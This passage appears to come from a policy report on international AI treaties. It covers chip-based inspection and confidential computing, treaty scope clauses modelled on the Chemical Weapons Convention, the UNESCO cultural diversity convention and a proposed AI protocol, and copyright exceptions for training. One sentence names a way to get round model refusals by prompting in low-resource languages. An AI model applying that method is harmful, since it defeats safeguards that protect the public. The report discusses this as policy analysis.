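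*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The researchers it covers broadly agree that both technologies can transform societies, have peaceful and military uses, and matter greatly to rival states. They also agree on the main differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has united governments about the danger. Most who discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and many advise against copying any single institution. Several conclude that inspectors should concentrate on chips because software is so hard to verify.

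This agreement is narrower than it sounds because Hatz included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. That mostly leaves out people who dismiss the comparison in a few pages. The works are still useful to sceptics, since Hatz finds that many draw warnings and concepts from nuclear history without proposing to copy its institutions.

### Models outside any monitored site

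Open-weight models are the clearest limit on what inspectors could see, because no inspector could find every copy. Gomes describes how free programs let people run compressed versions of these models on ordinary computers, with no cloud provider to keep a record. By 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models.

Gomes opposes simply restricting these models, partly because much of the world has few alternatives. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered chips suited to AI. A broadcaster elsewhere that wants subtitles in a language with few speakers can download a model or send its programmes to a computer abroad. If governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to supervise.

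Gomes would let model weights circulate and put the checks in the chips that run them, using security features like those in the first of Baker and colleagues' layers. In data centres, this is the same idea with the same technical problems. Extending it to home computers would put an inspection device in every machine that can run a good translation model, though older machines without the device would keep working for years. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing, partly to avoid government overreach, and accept that some dangerous uses may therefore go unseen.

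### The film studio under inspection

Suppose our studio is using an AI company's model to write a thriller. How much an inspector at the company's data centre learned about the script would depend on what the treaty required.

A ceiling on training compute would be the least intrusive option. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with undeclared training. The check shows whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. With the cloud provider's billing records, inspectors would also know how many chips a studio had rented and for how long. Even that could be commercially sensitive, because a studio that suddenly rents 200 chips for a month is probably finishing a film's effects, and a competitor might pay to know that.

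Inspectors would need different information to check a rule on how people use models. If a treaty required companies to block requests for help with biological weapons, inspectors would have to know the customers' prompts and the model's outputs. Baker and colleagues include prompts and outputs in the data that companies would declare, so the declared data would include the studio's unfinished script.

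They propose to protect such material with confidential computing. The company supplies encrypted data, and the inspectors supply a test. Both sides first examine the program that will apply the test to the data. A secure part of the chip then runs the program, keeps the data hidden from everyone and releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to show that the right program produced it. The British institute has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic. Ansari reports that the technique did not yet work across several AI chips at once. This limit may not prevent inspectors from checking one script, but it rules out checking the training of a frontier model.

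The protection is weakest when a script fails a test. Our thriller might include a scene in which a scientist explains how to spread a virus, and a fixed test could mistake it for a real request. Inspectors would probably want more detail than a single "fail", so someone might end up reading the scene. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much human auditors see, or even isolating volunteers while they work. Another option is an AI auditor whose memory is wiped after it examines the material, though in July 2025 they could not say when such systems would be reliable enough. A machine would therefore have to read every script, but most could pass without a person reading them.

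A short inspection result also protects a script better against theft than against censorship. Inspectors may need to keep their test questions secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. If one of those questions was whether a text mentions the Dalai Lama, even a one-word answer would reveal too much about a Tibetan broadcaster's script. Publishing the tests would reduce this danger but make them easier to cheat. Ansari concludes more generally that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

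Inspectors would be unable to see many cultural uses under any of these rules. If the studio cloned its actor's voice with an open-weight model on its own graphics cards, no data centre would have a record of it. Training our minority-language translation model would take about three millionths of what the 5,000-chip site could do in 100 days, far too little for power sensors to detect. Even a long script written on a commercial model would be a tiny part of the company's traffic. Baker and colleagues think only network taps and security features inside the chips might be precise enough to check uses that small.

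Inspectors would notice cultural uses that need thousands of chips, such as training a large video generator or recommending films to hundreds of millions of viewers. But the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to harm. The fake recording in Slovakia's election probably took no more computing power than dubbing a scene with the actor's consent, and a data-centre inspector would be unlikely to notice either. Checking published recordings would be a better way to find voices copied without consent.

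## Can a treaty separate harmful from beneficial uses of the same model?

A treaty can allow one use of a model and ban another, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals used to make both ink and mustard gas. Enforcing the distinction is harder for AI. Inspectors can check whether the amount of a chemical in a factory fits the purpose its owner claims for it, but a similar check on the use of a voice-cloning model could miss fraud, because a fraudster needs much less cloned speech than a film studio does.

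### Five kinds of scope clause

A treaty's scope clause states which objects, activities or people the treaty covers and which it exempts. Drafters have five main ways to write one, and many treaties combine several.

A treaty rule is easiest to apply when it lists the objects it covers. IAEA safeguards, for example, apply to a short list of nuclear materials. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of. As Lamberth and Scharre (2023) recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, European powers banned poison gas before the First World War only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, used canisters and was technically allowed. A list of AI tools that named voice-cloning programs could similarly miss a general-purpose model that can clone voices among many other uses.

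A technical threshold covers everything beyond a measurable limit. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including those with conventional warheads. Lamberth and Scharre explain that nuclear warheads were the real concern in such treaties, but missiles were easier to check. A ceiling on training compute would similarly restrict harmless models above the limit, and it would miss dangerous ones below it.

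A purpose test makes the same object lawful or unlawful depending on its intended use. A 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on a laser's power, so an army may still measure distances with a laser that could injure an eye. Lamberth and Scharre count this ban as a success so far. The weakness of a purpose test is that intentions are hard to observe and can change after the object is built.

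A sector or user test depends on who is acting, usually whether they are military or civilian. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, excludes national defence. Such tests fail when a product passes from one kind of user to another. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of drones for farming and photography that can navigate by themselves and follow people. The largest manufacturer, DJI, opposes any military use of its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. A user test can also leave a subject largely unaddressed. Diplomats negotiating the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were beyond their remit, while the main talks on military AI concentrated on what armed forces develop.

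An effect test covers anything that causes a specified harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) cites the ban on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body. The ban applies to glass, plastic or any later material, and a surgeon can recognise the injury. But an effect usually becomes visible only after the harm is done, and somebody then has to prove the cause, which was the difficulty with the Slovak recording.

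### How the Chemical Weapons Convention tests purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the leading example of a purpose test. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), starts by defining a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition also covers substances that have not been invented yet.

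Under Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only while their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Munitions specifically designed to do harm with such chemicals are also chemical weapons, even when empty.

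Article II(9) of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes. The first group is industry, agriculture, research, medicine and "other peaceful purposes", which would cover a printer's ink or a conservator's solvents. The others are protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement, including riot control.

Suppose a factory makes ink with thiodiglycol, a solvent that is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. It produces 100 tonnes of ink a year, 5% of it thiodiglycol, so it needs 5 tonnes of the solvent annually. A stock of 6 tonnes would be unremarkable. A stock of 60 tonnes would last twelve years, and the owner would have to explain it. Any amount of sarin, a nerve agent, would be inconsistent with making ink. The requirement on types and quantities thus gives inspectors physical evidence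 of the owner's intentions, which they cannot observe.

The purpose test also covers ordinary chemicals used as weapons. Chloropicrin is a pesticide when farmers use it to kill pests in soil, but it is a chemical weapon when used in a gas grenade. According to a news report in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), Dutch intelligence confirmed that Russian troops were using it, along with tear gas, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches. For tear gas, the user matters too, because police may use it in a riot but Article I forbids it as a method of warfare.

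### Which factories the inspectors visit

Inspectors could not check every toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. According to OPCW (2019) guidelines, the criteria for Schedule 1 include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively larger civilian markets. States must also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

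| Category | Example | Civilian use | Annual amount above which a site must generally be declared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Little or none | 100 g in a research laboratory |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Moderate | 1 tonne for thiodiglycol, and as little as 1 kg for the most dangerous |
| Schedule 3 | Chloropicrin, phosgene | Large-scale | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Very large-scale | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

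The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, and uses lists of chemicals, called schedules, and quantity thresholds to decide where to inspect. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use too much of it to track. It was still a chemical weapon when Syrian government forces dropped it from helicopters, because the definition doesn't depend on the schedules.

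Companies report to their governments, which report to the OPCW. Governments must declare the past year's activities by the end of March, and the next year's plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before that year begins. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 states with relevant activities eventually filed for 2024, but 21 of them missed the deadline, including Kuwait, which was almost a year late.

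Inspectors then visit a selection of sites to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants that make unlisted chemicals. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, whether or not the site has been declared.

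### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test but no inspectorate. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventive, as in vaccination. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents for hostile purposes.

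Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many don't, and no international inspectors check the reports. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

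Even with inspectors, the number of copies of an AI model someone holds would be weaker evidence of their intent than the quantity of a chemical is. Models are more like microbes in this respect. A laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax, and a small sample can grow into a large stock within days, so holding only a few vials is weak evidence of peaceful intent. AI models are even easier to copy.

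### Five hard cases

A film studio and a fraudster could use the same software to clone the same actor's voice. Both recordings might even contain the words "send the money tonight", as a line in a thriller or a message to the actor's accountant. A court could distinguish them by purpose, using the actor's contract and the accountant's bank records. Distinguishing civilian from military users wouldn't help, because most fraudsters are civilians. A ceiling on training compute would not cover either recording, because it limits how models are trained rather than how they are used.

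Suppose a studio uses a model to generate a battle scene, and a stranger cuts out twenty seconds and posts it as news from a real war. Clips from the video game Arma 3 have circulated as war footage in this way. The studio's purpose was innocent, so the treaty would have to cover the person who posted the clip, who may never have used an AI model. A label embedded in the file could show where the scene came from, but only if it survived the editing.

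A game-playing agent is software that learns to act in a virtual world, for instance by steering a racing craft around obstacles. Someone could adapt it to control an attack drone. A purpose test would make the adaptation unlawful without blaming the game's developer, but inspectors would have trouble finding it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the better approach of banning all small armed drones, however capable their software. Games and camera drones would stay legal because the treaty would cover the weapon instead of the agent. Manufacturers can also help detect misuse. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when someone mounts a weapon on one of its robot dogs or fires one nearby, although blank-firing guns on a film set might cause a false alarm.

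Harmful and beneficial uses are harder to separate for the translation model for a minority language. Exiled broadcasters could use it to subtitle programmes, and the government they fled could use it to read their messages. Both might get equally accurate translations. If negotiators copied the chemical convention's list of permitted purposes, the government could claim that its surveillance was law enforcement. If they exempted national security, as the Council of Europe's convention does, the government's spies might be free to use the model while the broadcasters had to follow the rules. A test that judged uses by their effects would help only if the exiles discovered the surveillance.

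A screenwriter who asks a model for working instructions to make a nerve agent may not want to hurt anyone, but a viewer could still follow the instructions. For fiction, a treaty's list of restricted items works best if it names dangerous information instead of software, though it would also have to avoid becoming a general limit on speech.

The chemical convention's requirement on types and quantities roughly corresponds, for text, to the level of detail. A screenwriter can make a scientist seem competent without giving the correct temperatures. Similarly, according to Boulanin and colleagues, researchers who showed that a drug-discovery system could design toxic molecules published the general logic of the experiment but left out the full details. AI companies already try to make their models refuse dangerous requests, but people can get round the refusals by asking in languages such as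 Zulu or Scots Gaelic, for which models have too little training data.

The table shows how each scope clause would treat the harmless and harmful versions of these uses.

| Case | List of objects | Technical threshold | Purpose | Military or civilian user | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned voice for dubbing or fraud | Covers both if it names cloning tools | Misses both | Separates them, with evidence of consent or deceit | Treats both as civilian | Separates them once the victim has lost money |
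| Synthetic film or forged war report | Covers both if it names video generators | Covers both or neither, depending on the model | Separates them if it covers whoever posts the clip | Separates them only if the forger is military | Separates them if someone can prove the harm |
| Agent for games or attack drones | Separates them if it names armed drones | Probably misses both | Separates them, but the adaptation is hard to find | Separates them once an army takes over the agent | Separates them after an attack |
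| Translation for subtitles or surveillance | Covers both or neither | Misses a small model in both uses | Separates them unless surveillance counts as law enforcement | May exempt the surveillance | Separates them if the victims find out |
| Dangerous instructions for a film or an attack | Covers both if it names the information | Covers both or neither, depending on the model | Lets an attacker pose as a writer | Treats most requests as civilian | Comes too late |

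### Why quantities help less with software

Thiodiglycol can be used to make ink or mustard gas. An ink factory uses up the chemical, so inspectors can compare its purchases with its output and look for a gap. This check wouldn't work for a voice model, because a studio that dubs a film with the model still has it afterward and could use it to make a fraudulent call.

The amount of output can even mislead an inspector. If the lead actor speaks for 20 minutes in the film, four dubbed versions need 80 minutes of cloned speech, while a fraudulent call might need 30 seconds. The studio would produce 160 times as much cloned speech as the fraudster, so an inspector who looked for unusually large amounts would start with the studio.

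Heavy use is still useful evidence of some abuses. An account that makes a thousand phone calls an hour in different people's voices is unlikely to be dubbing a film, and an agency that translates millions of private messages a day is unlikely to be writing subtitles. A company that runs the model on its own servers could notice this, but nobody would if an open-weight model were running on a private computer.

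Software also changes faster than factories. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could show inspectors a permitted version of a program and install a forbidden one after they leave. They suggest monitoring the software continuously or building its limits into the hardware. But under continuous monitoring, an innocent update just before a conflict might look like a breach.

### Is AI too general for a treaty?

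Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have uses almost everywhere. They think a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century agreement not to industrialise. They also doubt that governments could contain AI, because it is already widespread and many countries would have to agree.

They don't conclude that treaties are useless, however. Around 1900, states made rules for particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft and poison gas. Several of those rules failed. The law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, but this left the submarine vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so the rule didn't last. The failures didn't happen because diplomats couldn't define a submarine or because civilians also used engines. This suggests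 that a technology can be general while some of its uses are specific enough to regulate.

The history of weapons bans is less encouraging about cultural exceptions. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because complete bans are easy to understand. A ban on all cloned voices would be as clear as a ban on poison gas, but it would end licensed dubbing. A ban on cloning voices without consent, with exceptions for archives and satire, would protect more good uses but cause more disputes. Complicated treaties have also succeeded, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the US-Soviet treaties needed only two parties to agree and limited what they built in peacetime. Weapons bans are also a weak guide to dealing with fraud or forgery by civilians, where courts can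 interpret complicated rules case by case.

Boulanin and colleagues agree that most peaceful AI applications could also do harm, but note that this is true of machetes and cars. The terrorist group ISIS favoured Toyota pick-up trucks, and this did not lead to a treaty on them. Boulanin and colleagues think AI differs because it requires less skill from an attacker, works on a larger scale and may make new kinds of harm possible.

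They also asked a small group of experts to rate their concern about different misuses from 0 to 5. Fourteen of the 15 who answered gave the maximum score to political misuse, such as surveillance, deception and persuasion. Nine of 15 did so for cyberattacks, and only one of 14 for physical attacks. The sample is far too small to settle the matter, but the results suggest it would be difficult to ban dangerous uses and leave cultural ones alone. A treaty on armed drones can name the object it covers, but deception and persuasion depend on convincing voices, images and stories, which film studios also need.

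Boulanin and colleagues recommend measures that need no new treaty or agency. Universities could teach engineers to anticipate misuse, and governments could pay for independent tests and help small companies that cannot afford their own experts. They don't trust the industry to do this alone, because competition rewards companies that release products quickly, and companies have weakened their commitments under commercial and political pressure. These measures would help a developer who hadn't realised that the secret police could use a translation model, but they would do little to stop secret police who already had the model.

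### Leaving uses to national law

Negotiators could avoid most of the hard cases by having the treaty regulate models and leaving their uses to national law. Countries already punish fraud, and their courts routinely infer intent from contracts, messages and bank transfers. International inspectors seldom have such evidence or the authority to judge it. They are better suited to checking data centres. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on computing power work best during training.

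This division of labour would help our studio, which could show its actor's contract to a local court instead of its script to a foreign inspector. But the studio would still lose any tool that the treaty stopped companies from training. Model capabilities also spread beyond the companies that develop them. Open-source equivalents of the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and Meta's LLaMA leaked online despite the company's efforts to restrict access. Governments would therefore need laws on use whatever the treaty did about training.

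National law is weakest when the government is the harmful user. A state that reads exiles' messages is unlikely to prosecute its own police for it. It may also protect a forger whose false war reports target its enemies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a compromise. Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. In Britain, the 1996 Chemical Weapons Act does this, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the resulting declarations, inspections and licences. An AI agreement could likewise regulate models and require every party to outlaw a few uses, such as imitating a real person's voice to obtain money. Governments would probably agree on fraud sooner than on surveillance, because nearly all already punish fraud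 and many carry out surveillance themselves.

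## Could treaties on culture and copyright do the job instead?

Existing treaties on culture and copyright could address some harms from cultural uses of AI, such as copying works without permission. UNESCO's members are considering a protocol that would extend their 2005 convention on cultural diversity to AI. But neither kind of treaty limits dangerous models or would protect a film studio if an arms-control agreement took its writing assistant off the market.

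### What the UNESCO convention lets governments do

The Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions grew out of an argument about trade. In the 1990s, France and Canada feared that free-trade rules would treat their film quotas and subsidies as unfair to Hollywood. UNESCO adopted the convention in October 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against, and it entered into force in 2007. One of its main aims is to reaffirm each state's sovereign right to have a cultural policy.

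Article 6 lists measures that governments may take, including funding artists, reserving room for domestic works, setting rules on language, supporting public broadcasters and helping independent producers get access to the means of production and distribution. Our studio's government could therefore pay for the studio's dubbing software, fund a translation model for a minority language, or make streaming services show more local films. UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) found that 62% of developed countries, but only 5% of developing ones, already had quotas for domestic, regional or linguistic content on subscription video services.

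The convention covers at least some works made with AI. Article 4 recognises artistic creation "whatever the means and technologies used", but defines cultural expressions as those resulting from the creativity of "individuals, groups and societies". A film whose writers used an AI assistant easily qualifies, while a video that a model generated from a one-line request might not. A government could reasonably refuse to count such a video towards a quota for domestic works.

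Article 8 goes further in emergencies. If a government decides that some form of expression on its territory is at risk of extinction or under serious threat, it may take "all appropriate measures" to preserve it. A country whose dubbing actors were all losing their work to cloned voices might try to use this article. It would have to report what it did to a committee of 24 parties, which could make recommendations.

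All these rights belong to governments. A studio cannot use Article 6 to demand a subsidy, and a government that banned dubbing software would not violate that article. The studio's best argument would come from Article 2, which makes freedom of expression a condition of protecting cultural diversity. Article 2 also forbids using the convention to justify human rights violations, so a government could not cite its national culture as a reason to silence an exiled broadcaster.

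### What it obliges them to do

Most of the duties are mild. Under Article 7, parties "shall endeavour" to create an environment in which people can make and distribute their own cultural expressions, with attention to minorities and indigenous peoples. This duty would apply most directly to AI tools for small languages, but a government could comply even if its efforts failed. Contributions to the convention's fund for culture in developing countries are voluntary. The fund has supported 164 projects in 76 countries since 2010, about ten a year.

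Some duties are firmer. Every party must report to UNESCO every four years on what it has done, and Article 16 requires developed countries to give preferential treatment to artists, cultural goods and cultural services from developing ones. That could mean easier visas for a Senegalese film crew. But according to UNESCO's 2026 report, developed countries have applied Article 16 very little.

Under Article 25, parties that disagree about the convention must negotiate, and can then jointly ask a third party to mediate. If that fails, either can ask for conciliation by a commission. The commission normally has five members, two chosen by each side and a president chosen by those four. The parties must consider its proposal in good faith, but they don't have to accept it. A state can also opt out of conciliation when it joins the convention.

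*La Convention sur la diversité des expressions culturelles quinze ans après* (Varin and Guèvremont, 2019) calls UNESCO's convention on the diversity of cultural expressions a weakly binding instrument, but its subtitle also refers to the convention's effective implementation. Both judgements have some merit. All the countries that reported to UNESCO between 2021 and 2024 had a ministry or agency for culture with its own funding, although many would surely have had one without the convention. The convention's influence on AI is much harder to see. Of the 148 AI laws that UNESCO counted worldwide, only one had culture as its main subject.

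By February 2026, the convention had 160 state parties plus the EU. China is a party, but Japan and the United States are not. The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, after which it could join the convention only if UNESCO's General Conference invited it. Many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, but its absence matters less than it would for a ceiling on training compute, because governments can regulate what foreign companies sell on their territory. France can make an American streaming service promote French films without US consent. France would mainly have to worry about whether the United States could retaliate under another treaty.

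### The dispute over China's films and books

Article 20 deals with such conflicts. Under its first paragraph, parties must not subordinate the convention to other treaties, and must take it into account when they interpret those treaties or enter into new ones. Under its second, however, nothing in the convention changes their rights and obligations under any other treaty. Governments negotiating a ceiling on training compute should therefore consider how it would affect film-makers and small languages, but once they had ratified it, the convention would not excuse them for breaking it.

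A World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute showed how little a country can achieve with a cultural argument against a firm trade commitment. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised that within three years any company in the country could import almost any goods. But it still let only selected state-owned companies import books, newspapers, DVDs, music recordings and cinema films. The United States complained in 2007, in the case known as DS363.

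China replied that imported culture could harm public morals, which WTO law allows countries to protect by restricting trade, and that reliable companies had to check the content at the border. It cited UNESCO's texts on cultural diversity to show that books and films are not ordinary merchandise. It did not claim that the 2005 convention overrode its trade commitments. Article 20 of the convention would have made that claim very hard to defend, and the United States was not a party to the convention.

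China lost in 2009, first before a panel and then on appeal. The judges accepted that China could keep out prohibited content to protect public morals, but found that it did not need to limit importing to state companies to do so. Government officials could check the content themselves, which would restrict trade less. In a 2012 settlement over films, China agreed to admit 14 more foreign films a year in formats such as 3D and IMAX, and to give their producers a larger share of ticket sales.

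China had opened its market to companies that distributed "sound recordings", and argued in the case that this meant only physical objects such as CDs. The appeal judges decided that the words were general enough to include music sold over the internet, even if nobody had been thinking of that in 2001. A government that long ago opened its market for translation or film production could similarly find that its promise now covers AI services. If it then allowed only domestic companies to provide AI dubbing, it would have to defend the rule on grounds that trade law recognises, which do not include cultural diversity by itself.

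But DS363 was a hard case for culture because China had made an unusually broad promise and then favoured its own state companies. Governments can avoid the problem by promising less. The EU and Canada made no WTO commitments on film and television services, which leaves them much freer to impose quotas. UNESCO's report describes other methods, including reservations for particular policies and clauses that exempt culture from a trade agreement. Only about eight of the 269 trade agreements concluded since 2005 (3%) mention the convention by name.

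Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico exempts Canadian cultural industries, but lets the other two countries retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect. Some newer trade agreements also restrict governments from demanding a company's source code. A cultural rule that required streaming services to open up their recommendation software might conflict with such a clause, depending on its exceptions for regulators.

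### A protocol on AI

The convention's parties first tried to adapt it to the internet without changing it. In 2017 they adopted guidelines on the digital environment, and UNESCO's *Roadmap for the implementation of the guidelines* (2019) set out how governments might apply them. In December 2024, a group of 18 experts recommended adding a protocol, largely because of AI. The *Review of the coalitions participation in the 2025 intergovernmental committee* (2025) by CDCE, a Canadian coalition of creators' and producers' organisations, records that governments accepted the experts' recommendations 2 to 11 in February 2025 but not the first, which was the protocol.

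The Conference of Parties, the convention's highest body, met that June. It asked UNESCO's staff to revise the 2017 guidelines and to study whether a protocol or some other legal instrument would be feasible. CDCE announced that the parties had "committed to advancing the development of a legally binding protocol". This overstated the decision, because on a protocol the parties had asked only for a study.

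*Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) sets out the seven options that were before the conference. The brief is by the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), which represents creators, producers and publishers in about thirty countries and wants a protocol.

| Option | Binding? | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised guidelines | No | Governments can ignore them |
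| A general declaration | No | It would state principles without creating duties |
| An action plan | No | It depends on money and staff |
| A recommendation by UNESCO's General Conference | No | It would reach UNESCO members outside the convention, but only as advice |
| Amendments to the convention | Yes | They need ratification by two thirds of the parties, which is more than 100 |
| A declaration interpreting the convention | Yes, in IFCCD's list | It can clarify existing duties but hardly add new ones |
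| An additional protocol | Yes | It would bind only the states that ratified it |

In February 2026 the convention's committee discussed the options in Paris. CDCE (2026) reported near-unanimous support for a protocol, including from Canada, while Szczepanski (2026), a trade press article, reported support from a large majority of the parties. According to IFCCD (2026), the committee agreed to recommend that the Conference of Parties adopt a protocol.

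The Canadian government's own account is more guarded. Canadian Heritage's *Minister Miller reiterates Canada’s commitment to protecting its cultural sovereignty* (2026) calls a protocol a "legitimate tool" that Canada would consider if there was consensus among its partners. The release came out on 18 February, during the session, so Canada may have become more supportive by the end. But the committee has only 24 members and cannot adopt a protocol, however strongly they support one.

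The Conference of Parties will consider the question in March 2027, and seems more likely to decide whether governments should start drafting a protocol than to adopt a finished one. In 2025 CDCE expected a protocol no earlier than 2029, and IFCCD (2025) complained that an earlier plan had allowed for adoption in 2027. After adoption, each state would still have to ratify it.

### Protocol or guidelines?

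The argument for a protocol is that no existing text on AI and culture is both specific and binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention will be binding once in force, but it barely mentions culture. In December 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on culture and heritage adopted guidelines on applying the convention's principles in those fields, but they are only advisory. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has a section on culture that covers linguistic diversity, the visibility of local works and intellectual property. The recommendation isn't binding either, and IFCCD finds it too friendly to the technology. UNESCO recommends, for instance, training artists to use AI and studying whether works made with AI should have copyright.

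In September 2025, UNESCO launched an expert report on AI and culture. The report warns that algorithms could make culture more uniform and that large platforms could dominate it, according to ICCSD's *A New Expert Report from UNESCO Explores How AI is Transforming Culture* (2026). It urges governments to include culture in their national AI strategies, cooperate to protect linguistic diversity and teach people to use AI critically. Because independent experts wrote the report, it does not commit even UNESCO's members to anything.

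The IFCCD wants a protocol to cover generative AI, linguistic diversity, platform transparency and "discoverability" (how likely people are to come across a work they weren't looking for). Discoverability matters to our studio because few people will find a film dubbed into a language with few speakers if streaming services never recommend it.

Guidelines are faster, though, because the Conference of Parties can approve them for every party at once, without ratification, and revise them when the technology changes. A protocol adopted in 2029 would rest on what negotiators understood about AI in 2028. IFCCD accepts that a protocol would take up time that governments could spend on quicker measures, and it also supports revising the guidelines. It stresses the urgency by quoting Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's expert on cultural rights, who wrote in 2025 that there was no time "to plan lengthy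 and complex reforms", but her warning supports guidelines at least as well as it supports a new treaty.

Guidelines are weak because governments forget about them. CDCE notes that very few parties have used the monitoring system for the 2017 guidelines. A protocol might be neglected too if its drafters copied the convention's "shall endeavour" wording. If they wrote stricter duties, fewer states would ratify, and film industries in the countries that stayed out would see no change. The choice between a protocol and guidelines may therefore matter less than whether governments agree to a few precise obligations, such as a minimum share of local-language works in a streaming service's recommendations.

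Supporters of both instruments also disagree about what they should protect. At the February session, IFCCD objected to the revised guidelines recognising a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom. ECCD's *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026), a statement by the European coalitions, also asked for the draft to be reworked. Such a right could be the most useful part of the document for a studio that writes and dubs with AI, even as a guideline. The organisations that represent many screenwriters and composers fear that AI companies would use it to argue against paying these creators. The committee gave itself more time, and further work on the guidelines is planned for autumn 2026.

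Neither instrument would reduce the AI risks that worry people who want an arms-control treaty. The convention applies to governments' policies on cultural diversity, and IFCCD itself argues that a protocol should stay strictly within that field. A company could comply fully and still build a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

### What copyright treaties settle about training

Copyright treaties are older and stronger. The Berne Convention of 1886, which more than 180 countries have joined, requires each country to protect foreign authors as it protects its own and to give them certain minimum rights. The WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, includes most of Berne's rules and makes them enforceable through the WTO dispute system used against China in DS363. Several later treaties come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency.

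To train a model, a developer usually starts by downloading copies of large numbers of works. Article 9 of the Berne Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction "in any manner or form", and the conference that adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty in 1996 declared that storing a work digitally counts as reproduction. The treaties therefore cover the copies in a developer's training collection, but they don't settle whether the developer needs permission, because countries may make exceptions.

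A copyright exception must pass the three-step test. It must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. If a country let any company copy any screenplay for commercial AI training, screenwriters could argue that the exception covers an entire industry and so is not a special case. They could also argue that it destroys a market for training licences that studios and AI companies have begun to create. The companies could answer that a model rarely competes with any particular screenplay, and that nobody could negotiate with millions of authors separately.

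No international tribunal has applied the test to AI, but in 2000 a WTO panel applied it to an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel found that the law exempted most bars and restaurants, which was too many for a special case. The United States kept the law and paid $3.3 million to a fund for European musicians, covering three years. That precedent would help the screenwriters, but it also shows that a rich country can lose a case and keep its law by paying compensation.

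For now, each country decides for itself. The EU allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights-holder has opted out, and gives research organisations more freedom. Japan allows copying for data analysis, including AI training, if the purpose is not to enjoy the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. American courts ask whether the copying is "fair use". In June 2025 a judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

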